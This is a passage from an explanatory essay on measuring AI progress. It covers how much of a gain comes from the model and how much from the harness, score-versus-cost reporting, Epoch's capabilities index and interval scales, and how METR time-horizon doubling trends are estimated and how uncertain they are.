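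*R* = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *A*/*t* + *C*/*h* + *E*/(*th*)),

where *V*ₘ is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, *A* is how much the models' relative standing varies from task to task, *C* is how much it varies from harness to harness, *E* is what remains, and *t* and *h* are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. As *t* grows, *A*/*t* and *E*/(*th*) shrink towards zero, but *C*/*h* stays the same. If *C* is as large as *V*ₘ, a test with one harness can never exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four harnesses, the ceiling is 0.8.

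In the real data, rankings of particular model-and-harness pairs were very reliable, scoring between 0.935 and 0.994 depending on the benchmark. The reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.1. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, their reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

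The programmer can therefore use her 20 tasks in one harness to judge fairly well whether this year's combination of model and harness beats last year's, but the results are much weaker evidence about the models. She would learn more about the models by running the same 20 tasks in a second harness than by writing 20 new ones.

### What a score costs

The computing budget matters too, because a model with a larger one, as Fable 5 had on the Remote Labor Index, can try more approaches and check more of its work. But a larger budget often helps very little. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, two combinations of model and harness scored two percentage points apart, although one cost $171 to test and the other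 $1,577.

Newer models show a similar pattern. The company Snorkel AI runs a benchmark with 196 checkpoints that tests whether code stays sound as agents keep changing it. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 31.6% of the checkpoints in isolation at a very high effort setting and 29.1% at medium effort. The higher setting passed five more checkpoints but cost nearly three times as much, at $3.87 per checkpoint against $1.33. The two runs used slightly different versions of Codex, which might account for some of the small difference in pass rate.

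Harnesses can change the cost much more than the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and the run was also cheaper. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* list $87 for the full test in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, so extra spending can't explain the higher score.

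To hold the budget constant, the programmer has to choose whether to measure it in money, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) or time. If she allows each model $2 per task, a price cut will look like an improvement in the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, although a cheaper o3 is no more capable. Allowing each model the same number of tokens favours large models that cost more per token, and a time limit favours models on fast hardware.

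Prices can also mislead because providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and some combinations of model and harness get this discount more often than others. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* found that open models run in Claude Code through a reseller missed most of these discounts, which made the models look far more expensive than they did in Terminus 2.

Recording everything and plotting score against cost is safer. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) comes close to this. Vals AI ran the models in Terminus 2 and published the cost, tokens and time for each. GPT-5.5 solved 73.2% of the tasks at $0.76 each, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 70.0% at $0.88. If each model were run at several budgets, a reader could also see whether a new model reaches scores that the old one can't reach at any price, or only reaches the same scores for less money. Both are gains,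 but a forecast that models will do new kinds of work next year needs evidence of the first.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed a common scale for improvements to models and to the set-ups around them. It measures techniques such as better prompts, tools and harnesses by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique.

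Suppose a new harness raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If a similar model trained with four times the compute would also score 55% in the old harness, the new harness has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. This unit is useful because percentage points aren't comparable across benchmarks, and because it lets a forecaster compare a cheap software change with an expensive training run.

But it gives a stable answer only if the technique helps different models by similar amounts. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code would have a gain well above 1 for Opus 4.5 and below 1 for Opus 4.1, so no single figure describes the switch. The calculation also requires a family of models that differ mainly in training computation, and outsiders rarely have one for the newest commercial systems. The programmer doesn't, so the two-by-two table is more practical for her.

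### Models trained for their harnesses

Some people would object that if a company shaped its model and harness to fit each other, it makes little sense to ask what the model contributes by itself. AI companies now make both, and they can train a model in the harness they intend to sell with it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, and similarly argues that such scores are well defined only as properties of the model and harness together.

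The CORE-Bench results support this objection. The leaderboard's team had assumed that they could use one harness for every model, and wrote that Opus 4.5's jump might mark the end of that assumption. The team said it didn't know the cause, but suggested two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. In the second case, the harness was out of date and could be fixed without retraining any model.

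In other tests, performance seems to depend less on matching the harness to the model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost only a few points on Terminal-Bench when run outside their own companies' harnesses, and METR found no loss. Sonnet 4, which predates the 4.5 series, also did much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so tuning of the 4.5 models can't be the only reason Claude Code did well.

Even when a model and harness are closely fitted, the model gain is well defined once the tester names the harness, though no single figure holds in every harness. We would expect a large interaction if a company trained the two together, so a report that includes the interaction already accounts for this objection. If one of the four combinations of old and new model and harness can't run, for instance because the old model can't use the new harness's tools, the gain can't be split and only the joint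 gain is meaningful.

If the programmer is choosing between two subscriptions that each include a model and a harness, it is usually enough to compare their combined gains. The combined gain is not enough for her forecast, because she is assuming that models will improve as much again. If most of her gain depended on a new model and a new harness arriving together, she has to ask whether both will improve next year and whether they will still work well together.

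### A protocol for the comparison

The programmer needs to be able to run the old model a year later. Companies withdraw models, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling anyone. She should use dated versions where they exist, and she could include a model she can download and keep. She should also rerun last year's combination instead of relying on its old score. Jahani and colleagues did this in the copying experiment. The replay came several weeks after the original session, so they also regenerated the original images in case the models had changed.

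Next, she should run both models in both set-ups, several times per task. With 20 tasks, four combinations and three runs each, she would need 240 runs. If her tasks cost about as much as the ones in Vals AI's test, the bill would be around $200, so expense is a poor reason to skip the comparison for a private list. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which tests combinations of models and harnesses in this way on scientific tasks, remarks that researchers rarely measure the contributions of the model and the harness directly.

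She should set the same spending limit for all four combinations and record the tokens and time each one uses. If she can afford it, a second round at a higher limit would show whether the old model just needed more computation.

Prompts need the most care, because there are two fair ways to treat them. Replaying the old prompts unchanged shows what the new model gives her on the first day. To compare the best each model can do, she has to adapt the prompts to both, with the same number of hours and attempts, on practice tasks that aren't on her list. Otherwise, her extra work on one model's prompts will be counted as that model's capability. Large evaluators face the same difficulty. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the harness for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others.

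Her workflow is harder to reset, since she can't unlearn a year of experience. The simplest solution is to give each combination the saved request, let it work alone, and grade the outputs blind. This measures how well the model works alone, which may differ from how much it helps her. To include her own part, she would need either fresh tasks with a randomly chosen model for each, or colleagues who try the same task with different models, as in METR's comparison of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

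She should report all four scores before splitting the gain between the model and the set-up. She would then report a model gain of 25 points in the old set-up and 35 in the new one, and note that 20 tasks are too few to confirm the 10-point interaction.

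## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains in capability

The programmer's score rose from 25% to 75%, and another 50 percentage points would take it to an impossible 125%. She could instead measure the gain in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Her odds rose ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. Another ninefold increase would take them to 27:1, or a score of about 96%.

Statisticians often take the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because multiplying the odds by a given factor then always adds the same amount. Her log-odds rose by 2.2, from −1.1 to 1.1, and another rise of 2.2 would give 96%. Eliminating two thirds of her failures again would give 92%. Both rules fit the past year perfectly, because one change isn't enough to tell which quantity will stay constant. Because her list is short, sampling error alone leaves the log-odds forecast anywhere from about 74% to nearly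 100%.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only ranks things, so the runner-up in a race may have finished a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences on the scale are equal differences in the thing measured, so the increase in temperature from 10°C to 20°C is the same as from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and money do. Celsius doesn't, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, those temperatures are 293 and 283, less than 4% apart.

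A forecaster needs only an ordering to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress is getting faster or slower requires an interval scale, because it involves comparing two differences. Saying that progress is exponential requires a ratio scale, because it means that capability grows by the same factor in every period.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 40 on a test that only ranks them. The gains are 10 and 20, so progress seems to be speeding up. If we replace each score with its base-10 logarithm, we get 1, 1.3 and 1.6, and progress looks steady. If we replace each score *s* with −100/*s*, we get −10, −5 and −2.5, and progress seems to be slowing down. The models are in the same order every time, so the test gives us no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the others.

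A percentage score has equal steps and a true zero if we only care how many questions the model answered correctly. As Lewis points out, problems arise when we use the score to measure something else. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has scored 50% more than someone who gets 4, but few people would conclude that they are 50% better at maths.

### How Epoch builds its index

Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that is hard enough for new models is usually too hard for old ones. To put them all on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula:

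score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))),

where *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Rearranged, the formula says that the log-odds of the score are *α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b). On any one benchmark, then, the index treats equal steps in log-odds as equal gains in capability, which is the rule that gave the programmer 96%.

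The slope determines how many index points a step is worth. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

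The programmer's step of 2.2 would equal about 27 index points if her list had WeirdML's slope, and about 10 if it had ARC-AGI's. She can't tell from her two scores alone which is closer.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

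The zero and the size of a point on the index are arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, notes that adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties and doubling the slopes also leaves them unchanged. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in that paper and scores 150 now because Epoch has since fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10% higher index score therefore doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable.

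Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI also notes that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

The index also compresses many abilities into one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text.

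The newest scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI switched to its current statistical method, which gives better-justified margins of error, on November 4, 2026, according to its *Our latest work* page. It puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is about as wide as half a year of recent progress, and its calculation assumes that the shape of the curve is correct.

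### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 took between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven research-engineering tasks took about eight hours each. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours.

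The newer version has 228 tasks. About four people typically attempt each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value.

AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

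ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. For a model with *α* = 3.6 and *β* = 0.6, that is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

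The 50% point depends on the whole fitted curve, so a model's actual success rate on tasks of about that length can differ from 50%. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all the tasks lasting two to four hours. METR had just six samples in that range.

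The result also depends on whom METR times. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If slower workers took ten times as long on every task, every horizon would be ten times longer and the growth rate would stay the same. But if they were slowed by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones, the growth rate would change too.

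### Lewis's case against all the current scales

Lewis's August 2026 essay argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a justified interval scale, meaning one on which equal steps are equal gains. A score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect the capability people care about. A ranking can still be correct if both relationships are approximate, but an interval scale requires both to be nearly exact.

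The logistic curve sets the size of the steps in the Epoch index, but the data don't require that curve. If the programmer used the similar curve based on the normal distribution, an equal step would take her to 98% instead of 96%. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would take her to 100%. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the cut-off line explained about 87% of the variation in real benchmark scores and the logistic curve explained about 86%.

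Lewis thinks the choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture. The bigger problem is that the index depends on every benchmark following the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If harder benchmarks follow a different one, steady progress could look like acceleration or a slowdown. Without the shared curve, the scores show little more than how the models rank. Designers also keep making new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so the benchmarks used to measure capability change as capability does.

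Anchoring the index at two models doesn't solve this. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, because the liquids expand differently. As Lewis notes, scientists developed a real temperature scale by refining theory and measurement together over a long period, and AI has no comparable theory.

Lewis compares METR's time-horizon chart with a simpler one that shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. That percentage has risen in roughly straight lines, and each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in raw score become exponential gains in time horizon. The range of task lengths explains the 6-point figure fairly well. One second to 30 hours is about 16.7 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly across them, each doubling would contain 6% of the tasks. On such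 a set, a model series that solved 47%, then 59%, then 71% would gain 12 points each time, while its horizon would go from 4 to 16 to 64 minutes.

The exponential trend is still more than an artifact of arithmetic, because METR timed people separately from the models. Lewis accepts that the close relation between human time and AI success is an empirical finding, but suggests that human working time itself grows exponentially with difficulty. Research on test-takers supports this, since less able people tend to need some multiple of the time others need, rather than a few extra minutes. If so, a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals could reflect steady growth in ability.

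Lewis also shows that if every minute of time horizon represented the same amount of capability, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The margins of error are wide at this end of the scale, and on the 80% horizon the update was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But every exponential curve has this property, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. This is a good reason to reject minutes as a measure of capability, but not to reject their logarithm.

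### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by reanalysing results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve *f*, which can rise at different rates but can't fall:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*).

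The curve converts human time into difficulty for AI. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

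To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and used the rest to predict the results on them. Their flexible versions beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The methods gave nearly the same answers for the strongest systems.

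The flat stretch therefore matters more for the history of AI progress than for recent models. But METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be other flat or steep stretches beyond that. Anyone extending the trend to tasks that take a month can't use these data to work out how much harder those tasks will be.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, in log-odds. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly on a log scale (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved estimates of the horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the task lengths on its axis. The chart still shows exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute.

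### The apparent acceleration of 2024

Any claim that progress has sped up is uncertain if we don't know whether the steps on the scale are equal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of the best index score rose by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index grew about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after it, but cautions that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI companies were also making more use of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results.

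Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and comparing how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a combined score for mathematics. For these, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

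Lewis suggests that changes in the tests may have produced the acceleration. The index's new benchmarks from 2024 onwards mostly cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. On average, the slopes of these benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The index may therefore have shifted towards the skills that were improving fastest.

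On METR's chart, the acceleration begins when models solve about 25% of the tasks, which is where the single-step tasks end and the longer ones begin. Longer tasks could separate models more sharply because every step has to succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task with 20 such steps rises from 12% to 36%. METR's formula has a slope for each model but none for each set of tasks, so it can't correct for this difference. Steady progress could then seem to speed up as models moved from single-step tasks to longer ones.

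WeirdML fits Lewis's account, because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. Epoch's explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

The tests may not explain the whole effect. The index estimates a slope for every benchmark, so steeper benchmarks alone shouldn't make progress look faster. Lewis accepts that we would see the same pattern if the index had corrected for the slopes properly, and calls the evidence for an artefact far from conclusive. The mathematics score also accelerated, although it covers one subject and Epoch fitted it question by question. Lewis replies that the acceleration looks smaller there, and that the only component from before 2024 has a shallower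 slope, but admits that this may be wishful reading.

Kwa and colleagues' original study gives some evidence that the join between METR's task sets does not have a large effect on the trend. When they left out the single-step tasks, the growth rate of horizons in 2023–2025 was within 11% of the full set's rate for 2019–2025. But the study appeared in March 2025, too early to include many models from after the supposed change, and Lewis notes that the trend was steeper without the short tasks.

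Epoch also reached the same broad conclusions with four ways of selecting models, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Companies changed how they trained models at about the time of the acceleration, which is a plausible cause.

Progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up, though by an uncertain amount. Even if Lewis is right that the index shifted towards reasoning, reasoning models still had to get much better at reasoning for the shift to matter. There is less evidence that other abilities sped up, and Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on work that computers can check easily. A more direct test would recalculate the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks. Lewis didn't try this, because with so little data the acceleration could disappear even if it were real.

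The dispute affects what the programmer should consider a normal year. Both her measurements date from after 2024, when the index was rising by about 14 points a year. If she includes earlier years in her comparison, or if her work is less like mathematics and coding benchmarks, she should probably expect smaller gains.

### Why working time is still useful

The best reply to Lewis is that human working time has a practical meaning, whatever "true capability" is. An employer who wants to know whether AI can do a job that takes an employee all day cares how long the job takes because she pays for the employee's time. She doesn't need to know whether a two-day job takes twice as much intelligence.

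*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly argues that benchmark designers can stretch or compress a scale by choosing different tasks, whereas METR's time horizon estimates a quantity that exists outside the test. If METR added 100 ten-minute tasks, the raw scores of models that can do them would jump, but those models' time horizons should barely move as long as the new tasks are typical ten-minute tasks.

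Lewis accepts part of this reply. Since employers pay for labour by the hour, it isn't absurd to think a model is twice as productive if it can do tasks twice as long. But time horizons have so far been only loosely connected with productivity in real work. Lewis notes that they rose from about one hour to five while METR's estimates of AI's effect on developers went from roughly 20% slower to an uncertain 20% faster. He prefers economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, because they at least show what an improvement is worth.

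The reply therefore works for forecasts about working time. If a model's horizon has risen from one hour to four, a forecast of 16 hours next year is meaningful, and METR could check it. But it doesn't follow that the model is four times as capable, or that its users will get four times as much done.

Using a practical unit also doesn't determine whether the forecaster should extrapolate by adding or multiplying. After a rise from one hour to four, adding another three hours gives seven, while multiplying by four again gives 16. She doesn't need a theory of true capability to compare how well each rule would have predicted earlier results.

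The programmer can apply this by writing down how long each of her 20 tasks would take her without AI. The log-odds forecast of 96% implies that her set-up will solve about four of the five remaining tasks. That might be reasonable if the remaining tasks take two hours each and the ten newly solved ones took one hour each. If the remaining tasks take a week each, she should expect her set-up to solve fewer than four, even if AI improves as much as it did last year.

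## Fitting a trend line and deciding which tasks it speaks for

An employer can use time horizons without a theory of intelligence, but to forecast them she needs a trend. METR plots the base-2 logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ *H* = *a* + *x*/*d*,

where *H* is the time horizon, *x* is the release date in months and *d* is the doubling time. The constant *a* sets the level of the line, and 1/*d* is its slope. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth in hours.

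### How the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6

METR has published three main estimates of *d*. The last column of the table shows what each would do to a 40-hour horizon.

| Published | Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | 40 hours becomes, in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Released from 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | About 7 months | 3.3x | 130 hours |
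| January 2026 | Released since 2023 | 228, with more long ones | About 4.3 months | 6.9x | 280 hours |
| November 2026 | Recent leading models | A new set with much longer and more open-ended tasks | About 3.6 months | 10x | 400 hours |

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. Forty hours is a realistic starting point, since *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The gap between estimates widens over time. After two years, a 7-month doubling time gives about 430 hours, or eleven working weeks, and a 3.6-month one gives about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

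The table's apparent speed-up in progress coincides with changes to both the tasks and the range of models METR used. METR's January release lets readers examine the two changes separately. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones.

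The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimated time horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

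The starting date affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On the new tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. For the whole period since 2019 it is 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. At the 89-day rate, time horizons would grow about 17x a year, so 40 hours would become about 700 in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the same release, put the current rate at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024.

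A later starting date excludes models that companies trained in very different ways, but it also leaves fewer points to fit. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far and 185 days for 2024. Both figures are longer than the 109 days that METR's January release gives for 2024 onwards on the old tasks. A few more model releases, or a slightly different fitting method, can evidently change a short-run estimate a lot.

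METR's 95% interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, or growth of 4.8x to 10.6x a year. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is just inside that interval, so the drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026. There is much stronger evidence that the pace since 2023 has been faster than the 7-month average, because 196 days is well outside the interval.

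### Why early data can't settle the shape of the curve

All of these estimates assume that the trend is exponential. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, so that it grows eightfold each year. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours starts in almost the same place:

*H* = 1,000 × 8^*x* / (1,000 + 8^*x*),

where *x* is now the number of years.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
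|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 60 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 339 hours |
| 4 | 4,096 hours | 804 hours |

After two years the curves differ by 6%, far less than the error in any real estimate of a time horizon. After three years they still differ by only a factor of 1.5, even though the S-curve is about one and a half doublings below its ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, the S-curve would be at 487 hours in year three, too close to the exponential for anyone to tell them apart.

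METR gives essentially this reason for not fitting an S-curve. Its data show no slowdown, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It did compare the exponential with a straight line in hours and with a hyperbola, using models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, which can happen if doublings keep getting shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into 40 months.

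A milder kind of acceleration is harder to rule out. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 forum post, reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian version of item response theory. METR first estimates each model's time horizon and then fits a line through the estimates, whereas the reanalysis estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together. It tried four shapes for that trend, and all four predicted held-out data almost equally well. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

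| Trend in ability | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
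| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The post links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder. The central date for reaching that threshold differs by two and a half years depending on whether the trend is fitted with a straight line or a quadratic. The intervals around these dates are too narrow because the calculation treats the human completion times as exactly known.

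A METR researcher objected in the comments that the reanalysis had left out the models from 2019 to 2022, and guessed that over the full period only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit well. The post's author then added the older models, and the four curve shapes still predicted about equally well. But the longer record has a kink at about the time of the disputed 2024 acceleration, and no single smooth curve fits it well.

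The data contain some information about the shape of the trend. The power law could have shown either acceleration or a gradual slowdown, and the fit favoured acceleration. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the estimated date stayed where the starting assumptions had put it. METR's results are therefore some evidence against a slowdown that has already begun, but almost no evidence about whether one might begin in 2028.

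### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

If every time horizon is wrong by the same factor *k*, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. Any date a forecaster reads off it moves by *d* × log₂ *k*, where *d* is the doubling time. Because growth is exponential, even large errors of this kind move the date relatively little. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor-of-two error moves it by 4.3 months, and a factor-of-ten error moves it by about 14 months.

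*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. METR treats its average human time for each task as exact. The reanalysis, from late November, allowed for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves were less stable. If the people METR timed were all unusually slow or fast, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, which would move a forecast date by about five months. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because someone who gives up on a task would have needed longer to finish it.

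Stronger programmers may have taken on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data from METR. If they did, METR's times for long tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones, and newer models have improved faster than the chart's slope shows.

The level is most uncertain for the newest models. Cotra reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is nearly 16 months of growth at 4.3 months per doubling. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model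 would fail half the time.

In a March 2026 note, METR used the same model to show how much an estimate can depend on the analyst's choices. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the change came from a handful of research-engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed on every attempt and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, so the scores may well be legitimate.

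The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the success curve. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those few failures makes the whole curve shallower, which extends it further into the long tasks. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

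The task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, just as the highest exam scores tend to include some good luck. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

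Most of these corrections would lower the newest models more than the older ones, which would also make the line less steep. A cut of 35% is about 0.6 of a doubling. Three years at 4.3 months per doubling contain 8.4 doublings, so cutting only the last point by 35% would reduce the growth between the first and last points by about 7%. Over one year, which contains 2.8 doublings, the same cut would reduce the growth by 22%. Errors in the level therefore affect a forecaster who compares only this year's best model with last year's much more than one who uses the whole line.

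### Which tasks are on METR's chart

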